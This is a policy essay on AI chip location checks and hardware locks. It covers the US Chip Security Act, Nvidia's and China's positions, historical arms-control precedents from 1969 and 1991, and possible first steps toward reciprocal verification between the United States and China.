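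Supporters of the Chip Security Act present it as a way to win a race. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chair Brian Mast says it would be nonsensical to give China "any capability, inroad, or advantage." A reciprocal lock would give China a veto over American data centers, so the unanimous vote for tracking exports is very little evidence of whether Congress would accept one.

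### From a location check to a lock

The most demanding check in the act is a ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometers from the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in southern Malaysia. A reply from there could arrive within a few milliseconds. If smugglers had moved the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so to fake a nearby location, the owner would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a machine near the server.

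A late reply doesn't prove smuggling, because the network may be slow, and a data center with no internet connection can't reply at all. An inspector would have to find out what happened, and the chip would keep working in the meantime.

A manufacturer could turn this check into a lock, similar to an operating license, by adding firmware that stops the chip after several missed pings. Critics of the act have good reason to ask who could make this change later, since it is fairly small technically but would have very large political consequences.

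### Industry is divided on tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposed the act three weeks before the committee vote. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the group's president, John Neuffer, called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing to require them could reduce global trust in American chips. The committee's version partly addresses these concerns by allowing inspections and company attestations as alternatives. Those would still cost companies money, and foreign customers might still object to them.

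Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the act, says the company told him something different in private. According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, Foster said Nvidia's representatives responded to the tracking measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster also has an interest in showing that his bill is workable.

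Nvidia's own products make his account more believable. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. Its data could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Unlike a cooperative customer, a smuggler would try to disconnect the chip or send false information.

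Six other companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the act, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They expect better verification to bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. Huizenga's amendment gives some basis for that expectation, because Commerce would have to report any recommended changes that would make export rules more flexible for chips with security mechanisms.

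Some opponents worry more about sabotage than cost. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the same chips would go into American government, military and business systems, and an attacker who found a flaw in the security mechanism might locate or even disable them. Part of its argument is about studying ways to modify chips' functionality, and the June amendment no longer mentions that study. But any new mechanism that accepts outside messages gives attackers another place to look for flaws, even if it only reports a location.

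### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's public objection is to remote shut-offs and secret access. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post in August 2025 that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. This does not contradict Foster's account, since a company that can track its chips may still oppose any way of turning them off.

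Reber mainly argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. The government might intend to use the switch only against smugglers, but a hacker or foreign intelligence agency that gained control of it could disable hospitals, banks and research centers the government wants to protect. If the switch were part of the circuit, engineers could not remove it with a software update.

His historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the government could recover the keys to listen in with legal authorization. Researchers found flaws, including one that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Foreign buyers also had little reason to want a device that the US government could listen to.

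Reber rejects the common comparison between chip locks and the features that find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use those features and controls them, whereas someone other than the chip's owner controls a kill switch.

The argument is strongest against a secret switch that one government or company controls. A reciprocal lock could have a published design, require signatures from several states and allow basic computing to continue during a dispute. But it would still put the same mechanism in millions of chips. If an attacker learned to forge its licenses or block their delivery, the damage could be much greater than the damage from a flaw in one company's data center.

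Reber's denial also describes only what Nvidia's chips contain now, but buyers have to worry about what Nvidia could add through a firmware update, such as a license requirement. Owners could refuse the update, which offers some protection, but they might then miss fixes for real security flaws.

### The dispute over the H20

Reber wrote days after Chinese officials publicly questioned Nvidia about backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in mid-July to allow it again. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks and hand over supporting documents.

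The regulator gave two reasons. American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely shutting down chips was already mature. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

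A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *People's Daily* said that Nvidia had to provide convincing proof of security to regain Chinese users' trust. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. It also criticized the H20's performance and energy use, which are unrelated to backdoors.

Beijing had other reasons to discourage the H20, such as helping Huawei and gaining leverage in trade talks, but the security worry had some basis. A bill before Congress at the time called for a study of ways to change how smuggled chips function. In August 2025, news agencies reported that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. Nvidia also could not easily prove that a chip as complex as the H20 contained no hidden circuit.

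The dispute shows that a proposed lock can affect a rival's behavior before anyone builds it. The Chip Security Act had not reached a committee vote, and its first requirement was only a location check, but Chinese officials still used the possibility of stronger controls as an argument against American chips.

### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

According to press reports, Chinese officials gave companies increasingly direct instructions after the H20 dispute. In August 2025 they urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government-related work. In September they told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. By November, new data centers with state funding had to use domestic AI chips, and some still under construction had to remove foreign ones.

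In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of a much better chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to review export applications case by case. Some members of Congress objected. Roll Call (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced a bill to ban such sales. Faisal describes a narrower bill, the AI Overwatch Act, as banning the sale to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

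Beijing's response to the H200 was mixed. In January, press reports said that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let the chip in, and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, the government reportedly gave several large companies conditional approval to import a first batch of several hundred thousand chips.

Chinese leaders probably would not have approved so many chips if they had been sure that Washington could switch them off. They may have thought a shut-off unlikely, or accepted the risk because their companies needed the computing power. Either way, Beijing seems willing to depend somewhat on foreign chips as long as it can limit their number and use domestic ones for the most sensitive work.

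The Chip Security Act could reopen the argument over backdoors. Huizenga's June amendment would apply the checks to covered chips exported to any foreign country, which would seem to include H200s sold legally to China. Commerce could choose different checks for different countries, but all the listed options would send information about Chinese data centers to American companies or officials.

Chinese officials have already objected to the package as a whole. According to Chow, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told reporters in July 2026 that the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Liu was talking about export restrictions and supply chains, and did not say what kind of verification China might accept.

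This suspicion makes later locks harder to impose from outside China. As Chinese companies replace Nvidia chips with Ascends, an American lock on exports would affect a shrinking share of China's computing power. To cover the rest, Washington would need Beijing to put locks on Chinese-made chips.

### What China has said about verification

Chinese officials do not appear to have said publicly whether they would accept foreign-approved locks on Ascends. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in 2023, opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. That is a clear objection to an export-only lock, but how it would apply to a lock that China helped design and that also restrained American chips is less clear.

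Some prominent Chinese scientists have been more open to the idea. In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in signing a statement in Venice that called for work on verifying AI safety claims, including those that states make to one another. It named mechanisms on AI chips as one possible method and called on countries to develop and test such methods together. The scientists were not speaking for the Chinese government, and verification would not necessarily let another state stop a chip.

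A jointly controlled lock would address some of the complaints that Chinese officials made about the H20. Chinese engineers could inspect the design, Chinese approvers would have to sign its rules, and Nvidia's chips in the United States would carry the same lock. But it would also require a new concession from Beijing, because Huawei's chips would need American consent too. In the H20 dispute, Beijing was guarding against possible American control of American chips, and it could avoid that control by buying from Huawei.

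Washington has not had to decide whether to accept locks on chips at home either. Congress has considered what buyers of American chips should have to prove, but has left chips in American data centers alone. Its reluctance to require kill switches even on exported chips suggests that locks on domestic chips would meet strong resistance. But lawmakers were weighing lost sales and security flaws against the benefit of catching smugglers. An agreement that also restrained China's most advanced AI projects would offer them much more.

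## Whether the leader could lock its own chips first

The United States could put locks on chips in its own data centers without an agreement with China. Congress could require the locks, or companies could install them voluntarily. The risk would depend mostly on who held the signing keys. If an American agency signed every license, China would get some evidence of restraint but no power over American computing. If the chips also needed a Chinese signature, China could stop them while its own Ascend chips kept running.

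### The case for going first

A state that expects to fall permanently behind in AI has a reason to act while it still can, and promises from the leader may not reassure it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that rivals deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement they call MAIM. Aarne and Petrie describe mutual vetoes over computing as a less dangerous variant of it. With a key, China could slow an American project without a cyberattack or a missile. One side has to make the first offer, and the leader would take the least risk in doing so because it has the most chips.

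Locking its own chips first would also let the United States show whether the technology works. Beijing has little reason to put a foreign-approved lock on its Ascend chips before somebody shows that the lock doesn't break chips or leak secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for pilot programs and attempts to defeat the equipment, so that states have tested technology to choose from when they want an agreement. The United States could run these pilots and tests alone. A working example would also give China something specific to copy before the two governments had agreed on a full treaty.

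How much a step reassures China depends on whether a leader that planned to race would take it too. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that Washington would honor a limit on AI. Suppose also that Washington would take the step 80% of the time if it meant to honor the limit, and 20% of the time if it didn't. After seeing the step, Beijing should raise its estimate to 73%, which is 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). But if the step requires Washington to give up so little that it would take it 70% of the time even without meaning to honor the limit, the estimate rises only to 43%.

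The steps that Congress would pass most easily are therefore likely to reassure China least. Evidence that a lock works avoids this problem because Chinese engineers can check it regardless of US intentions.

### The case against

Vice President JD Vance gave a short version of the main objection in May 2025. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him about pausing dangerous AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes his concern that Americans could then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He made the remark in passing, in an interview mostly about deportations, tariffs and his faith, according to RealClearReligion's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), and he did not rule out a pause. But a foreign-held key should worry him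 more than a pause, since the United States could end a pause whenever it liked.

Restraint by one side may also do little to reduce the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an AI system that, if left unsecured, would help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. If American companies took precautions and Chinese companies didn't, the Americans would fall behind and terrorists could still get such a system. Officials in Beijing have the same worry about the United States. Both governments appear to have retreated from stricter safety proposals for fear of falling behind, and some in China have argued that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

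In the worst case, every American chip would need a Chinese signature and China would refuse to sign. The United States would then need about six months to make its first million H100-equivalents of unlocked chips, while China would lose nothing and keep making Ascends.

The United States would not have to lock every chip, however. It has about 7.2 times as much AI computing power as China, so it could make up to 86% of that power depend on China's signature and still have as much as China if China refused to sign. If it locked half, it would still have 3.6 times as much. But losing half of its computing power overnight would do great economic damage, and a lock that left the United States so far ahead might not reassure a rival that fears being overtaken.

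According to Aarne and Petrie, leading states would much rather offer a sovereignty guarantee than a balance-of-power guarantee. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead. Under the narrower sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps advancing but promises not to threaten others' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A lock on general-purpose computing is a balance-of-power guarantee and would require the leader to give up much more.

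China has good reasons to refuse the narrower promise. If someone invented an unforeseen technology that threatened China's deterrent, China might by then be too far behind to respond. This promise is the one Washington would most like to offer, but it is very hard for Beijing to verify because doing so could eventually mean monitoring the whole American research system.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

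States have sometimes made large cuts in their weapons without waiting for a treaty. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also take tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in normal circumstances. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar pledges eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

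The National Security Archive (2016), which published declassified documents on the episode, calls it "real disarmament at lightning speed." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* reports that the historian Raymond Garthoff described it as the arms race running in reverse.

The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 and by 2003 had destroyed about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles. Gorbachev promised more. A CIA assessment from November 1991, excerpted by the Center for History and New Media, estimated that carrying out his pledges would mean destroying almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads. A Soviet list of measures in the *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary*, a manuscript by one of Gorbachev's advisers, sets 2000 as the date for destroying the warheads of tactical missiles and artillery shells, and notes that the Soviet effort went further than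 the American one.

Neither side could verify much of this. The pledges included no inspections, and outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal ranged from 12,000 weapons to nearly 21,700, so a 75% cut could have left anywhere from about 3,000 to 5,400. Russian ministries later said they had practically fulfilled the pledges, but Russia released few details, and in 2005 the US State Department was still complaining that Russia had not accounted for several kinds of weapon.

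Both governments could tolerate this because they had kept so many nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* pointed out at the time that the Trident missile submarine, which Bush's proposal did not affect, could still destroy the Soviet Union's 50 largest cities within 30 minutes of launch. A few thousand hidden artillery shells would not have removed that capability.

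Bush also had reasons to act quickly. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, he worried that the Soviet government might lose control of its short-range weapons, and each one it withdrew made the United States safer. He knew that Moscow was interested, too, because his initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. China has made no comparable public proposal about locks.

The exchange also shows how a rival can match a step while giving up little. Gorbachev said he would take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert, but his figure included some that the Soviet military had already deactivated, according to a CIA paper in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*. China could similarly answer an American lock by locking Ascend 910Cs that it was about to retire. An American offer would therefore have to specify which chips count as a match.

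### The renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

An earlier American step had a much worse outcome. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all biological warfare and confined the American program to defensive research. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), which set out his order, still allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defense required it. The United States also kept chemical weapons for retaliation, and the CIA was to continue monitoring other states' biological programs.

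The United States destroyed its biological weapons stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, while it was negotiating a treaty with the Soviet Union to ban the weapons. The treaty was based on a British draft, but the two governments removed the draft's provisions for on-site verification and its ban on research, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program.

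That program eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight of its factories were on standby for a major war and together could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such program ever.

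Western governments got an insider's account in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials asked Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the program, without success. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Two months after the last request, he and Bush began their nuclear withdrawals, so Gorbachev was cooperating with Bush on nuclear weapons while lying about the program.

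The Soviet Union could not verify American restraint either, and American agencies made it harder to believe. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that this deception did not cause the decision to violate the treaty. But the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggests that the deception may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax program. Both could be true, since deciding to cheat and deciding how much anthrax to make are separate choices. China might similarly hear of a secret American data center, real or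 invented, and stop trusting the chip locks it could see.

The United States took on fairly little risk itself when it renounced biological weapons, because it still had nuclear weapons and Soviet biological weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Europe and China were more likely targets. Allies could also bear much of the risk of a one-sided chip lock, especially Taiwan, whose factories the United States would need if it had to replace its locked chips.

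### How AI chips differ

Nixon and Bush gave up weapons that their own government owned. Private companies own most American AI chips, so a president would need their consent or an act of Congress to lock them. The chips also earn money, whereas a stored nuclear artillery shell only costs money to guard. Keeping the chips unlocked is therefore much easier to justify to voters and shareholders.

Neither president gave Moscow any control over the weapons that remained. The United States reserved the right to put tactical nuclear weapons back on its ships in a crisis and did not need Soviet permission. A chip lock would be similar if the United States held the key, but giving China the key would go much further than anything either country did in 1969 or 1991.

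AI chips also have no clear equivalent of the Trident submarine, a reserve that would protect the United States even if China cheated. A large stock of unlocked chips could do this for a while, but total computing capacity is growing so quickly that a stock that looked ample in 2026 could be small by 2028. Factories for advanced chips would be easier to verify than biological weapons laboratories because they are much harder to hide, but a chip's purpose is as hard to see from outside as a laboratory's.

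### Limited first steps

The United States could begin with a much smaller step than locking every chip. The table compares five possible steps, with an American agency holding the keys unless stated otherwise.

| First step | Cost to the United States | Evidence for China | Way back | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot data center | Slower work on a few thousand chips; some secrets | Whether the lock works, but little about other chips | Remove the equipment | A willing company; Congress for money; the military only if it uses the site |
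| Verification without shut-off | Some working time; more secrets | How declared data centers use their chips | Stop cooperating | Congress, to bind companies; the military, for exemptions; allies that host American data centers |
| Locks only on new chips | New designs, and a growing share of chips with locks | Whether new chips have locks, but nothing about old ones | Issue permanent licenses | Congress; chip designers; the military; Taiwan, where factories would add the locks |
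| Lock that ends unless China matches it | As above, for a fixed period | A public offer with a deadline | Automatic | As above, though an end date should win more votes |
| Keys held by a third state | An outsider could stop the chips | That Washington cannot free its chips alone | The third state's consent, or new chips | Congress, probably through a treaty; the military; companies; the third state |

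#### A pilot data center

A pilot could use 10,000 older H100s, less than 0.1% of American AI computing power. At about $30,000 each, the chips would cost $300 million. If the locks and inspections took 5% of the chips' working time, the loss would equal 500 chips, or $15 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting pilots through voluntary company commitments or partnerships with government AI safety institutes, and perhaps holding a public contest to break the equipment.

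The site should not hold any valuable models. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model, although training one in secret would require compromising many. If the chips ran only harmless work, American and Chinese engineers could let licenses expire, attack the enclosures and practice settling disputes.

A pilot would also be the safest place to try a Chinese key. If Beijing refused to sign, 10,000 chips would stop and nothing important would depend on them. Washington could see how Beijing used this limited power before considering anything larger.

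#### Verification without shut-off

Of these steps, verification could reach large data centers soonest, because owners could add network taps and power sensors without replacing their chips.

China would learn whether the owners of declared American data centers were using them as they said, but nothing about undeclared ones. The United States would learn nothing about China until China opened its own sites. American companies would object to revealing secrets for so little in return. An agreement could limit the reports to a few facts, such as whether any training run had exceeded an agreed number of operations.

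Some companies would also fear that monitoring equipment might later be used to shut their chips off, a fear that shaped the Chip Security Act. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that if a mechanism could both monitor chips and shut them off, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Installing taps and sensors that cannot stop a chip would be simpler.

#### Locks only on new chips

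Exempting existing chips would leave the United States with a large unlocked reserve, but growth would quickly make that reserve less important. If total computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year and nobody retired any chips, new chips would make up 62% of the total after one year and 85% after two.

If the United States held the keys to its own chips, the main drawbacks would be the redesign and the risk of a security flaw. If China held them, the American reserve of unlocked chips would matter a great deal. The United States starts with about 7.2 times as much computing power as China. If both countries' totals grew at the same rate and only new American chips had locks, the two would have roughly equal amounts of unlocked computing power after two years. By then, a policy that seemed cautious at first would expose the United States to most of the danger of locking every chip.

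Congress could prevent this by capping the share of chips that need a foreign signature. The military would probably also insist on an exemption. China could reasonably ask how many chips the exemption covered, and the Pentagon might refuse to answer.

#### A lock that ends unless China matches it

A time limit would address Vance's objection most directly. The United States might lock a tenth of its new chips for two years and let the locks lapse unless China put equivalent locks on a stated share of its Ascends. Yeltsin made a similar conditional offer in 1992, when he pledged to halve Russia's stock of air-delivered tactical nuclear weapons and to put the other half in storage if the United States did something similar. The United States still keeps air-delivered nuclear bombs in Europe.

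The period would have to be long enough for China to respond. Adding hardware to a chip design takes at least a year, and an Ascend takes about eight months to produce, so China would need at least 20 months to match a lock built into the die. It could match a lock on the circuit board sooner.

Unlike an ordinary operating license, this kind of lock would free the chip on its end date, so an owner trying to escape it would set the chip's clock forward instead of back. The chip would need a reliable clock or a signed release message from an American agency when the deadline passes. China could not stop the agency from sending the message early, but it might notice the early release if the chips were under inspection.

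Somebody also has to decide whether China has matched the step. If only Washington decides, Beijing may suspect that no response will ever be good enough, so the offer should specify in advance which chips are covered, how many, and which tests will be used.

#### Keys held by a third state

A third state could hold the key so that neither rival controlled the other's chips. Suppose Switzerland agreed to renew the licenses for American chips every month unless inspectors reported a violation of published rules. China could not stop the chips over a tariff dispute, and the United States could not secretly unlock them.

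Both governments would pressure the key holder and try to steal the key. China might doubt that any state with close American trade or military ties would withhold a license. The United States would worry that a fire, a coup or a change of government could interrupt renewals. Letting either of two states renew the licenses would reduce that risk but weaken the lock.

This step is the hardest of the five to reverse, because the United States would have to make new chips if the third state refused to release the old ones. It makes little sense as a first step, except in a pilot.

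### What the public and the companies support

Americans are worried enough about AI to support some restraint. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

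Neither question was about whether a foreign government should be able to switch off American chips. Someone who wants AI to slow down might prefer that American regulators do it, and might see a Chinese-held key as a further danger. The polls are fair evidence that voters would tolerate the cost of a pilot or of monitoring, but very weak evidence that they would accept a foreign-held key.

Leading AI companies have moved in the same direction as the public. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its head of research, Jakub Pachocki, set out a plan for the company. They called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In a later policy post, OpenAI asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop,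 and warned that other developers around the world, including makers of open models, would increasingly approach today's frontier.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. AI labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would measure progress by perplexity, as Pachocki suggested. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

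Anthropic replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward.

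This disagreement matters for locks because a chip cannot measure a model's perplexity by itself. Someone has to run an agreed test on the finished model, and two rival states would have more reason to cheat on it than two American companies would. A lock that counted operations would include reinforcement learning but miss improvements in algorithms. Governments might need limits on both perplexity and operations.

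The exchange shows that at least two leading companies are willing to discuss common limits and publish measurements, but not that they would accept Chinese inspectors, let alone a Chinese key. A limit that American labs enforce on one another would also leave Chinese labs unrestricted, so the companies would soon face Vance's question too.

### Conditions for a first step

A first step could probably win approval as long as it would leave the United States little worse off if China did nothing. Bush's 1991 withdrawals met that test. For chips, a step that meets it might be a commercial pilot with no frontier models or military work, at a company that volunteers and is reimbursed for its costs. The pilot would be easier to defend if it also made American data centers more secure, for instance by making it harder to steal models or tamper with chips.

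The United States would also have to tell China exactly what it wanted in return. A fair match for 10,000 H100s would be about 20,000 Ascend 950DTs in one Chinese data center, with the same tests and the same access for inspectors. If China declined by the deadline, the United States could remove the equipment and keep what its engineers had learned.

Verification of large commercial data centers could follow if the pilot protected companies' secrets and China opened comparable sites. This wider verification would probably need a law, since few companies would volunteer while their competitors stayed out. The law would have to specify what inspectors may see and how the military's exemption works.

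A foreign key on a large share of American chips would require much more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as shocks that led governments to cooperate quickly, and a serious AI disaster or near miss might have a similar effect. Even then, Congress would want Taiwan's help secured in case the locked chips stopped working, and a cap on the locked share that kept enough American computing outside China's reach. It would almost certainly also want working locks on most new Ascends first, in which case the American lock would no longer be unilateral.
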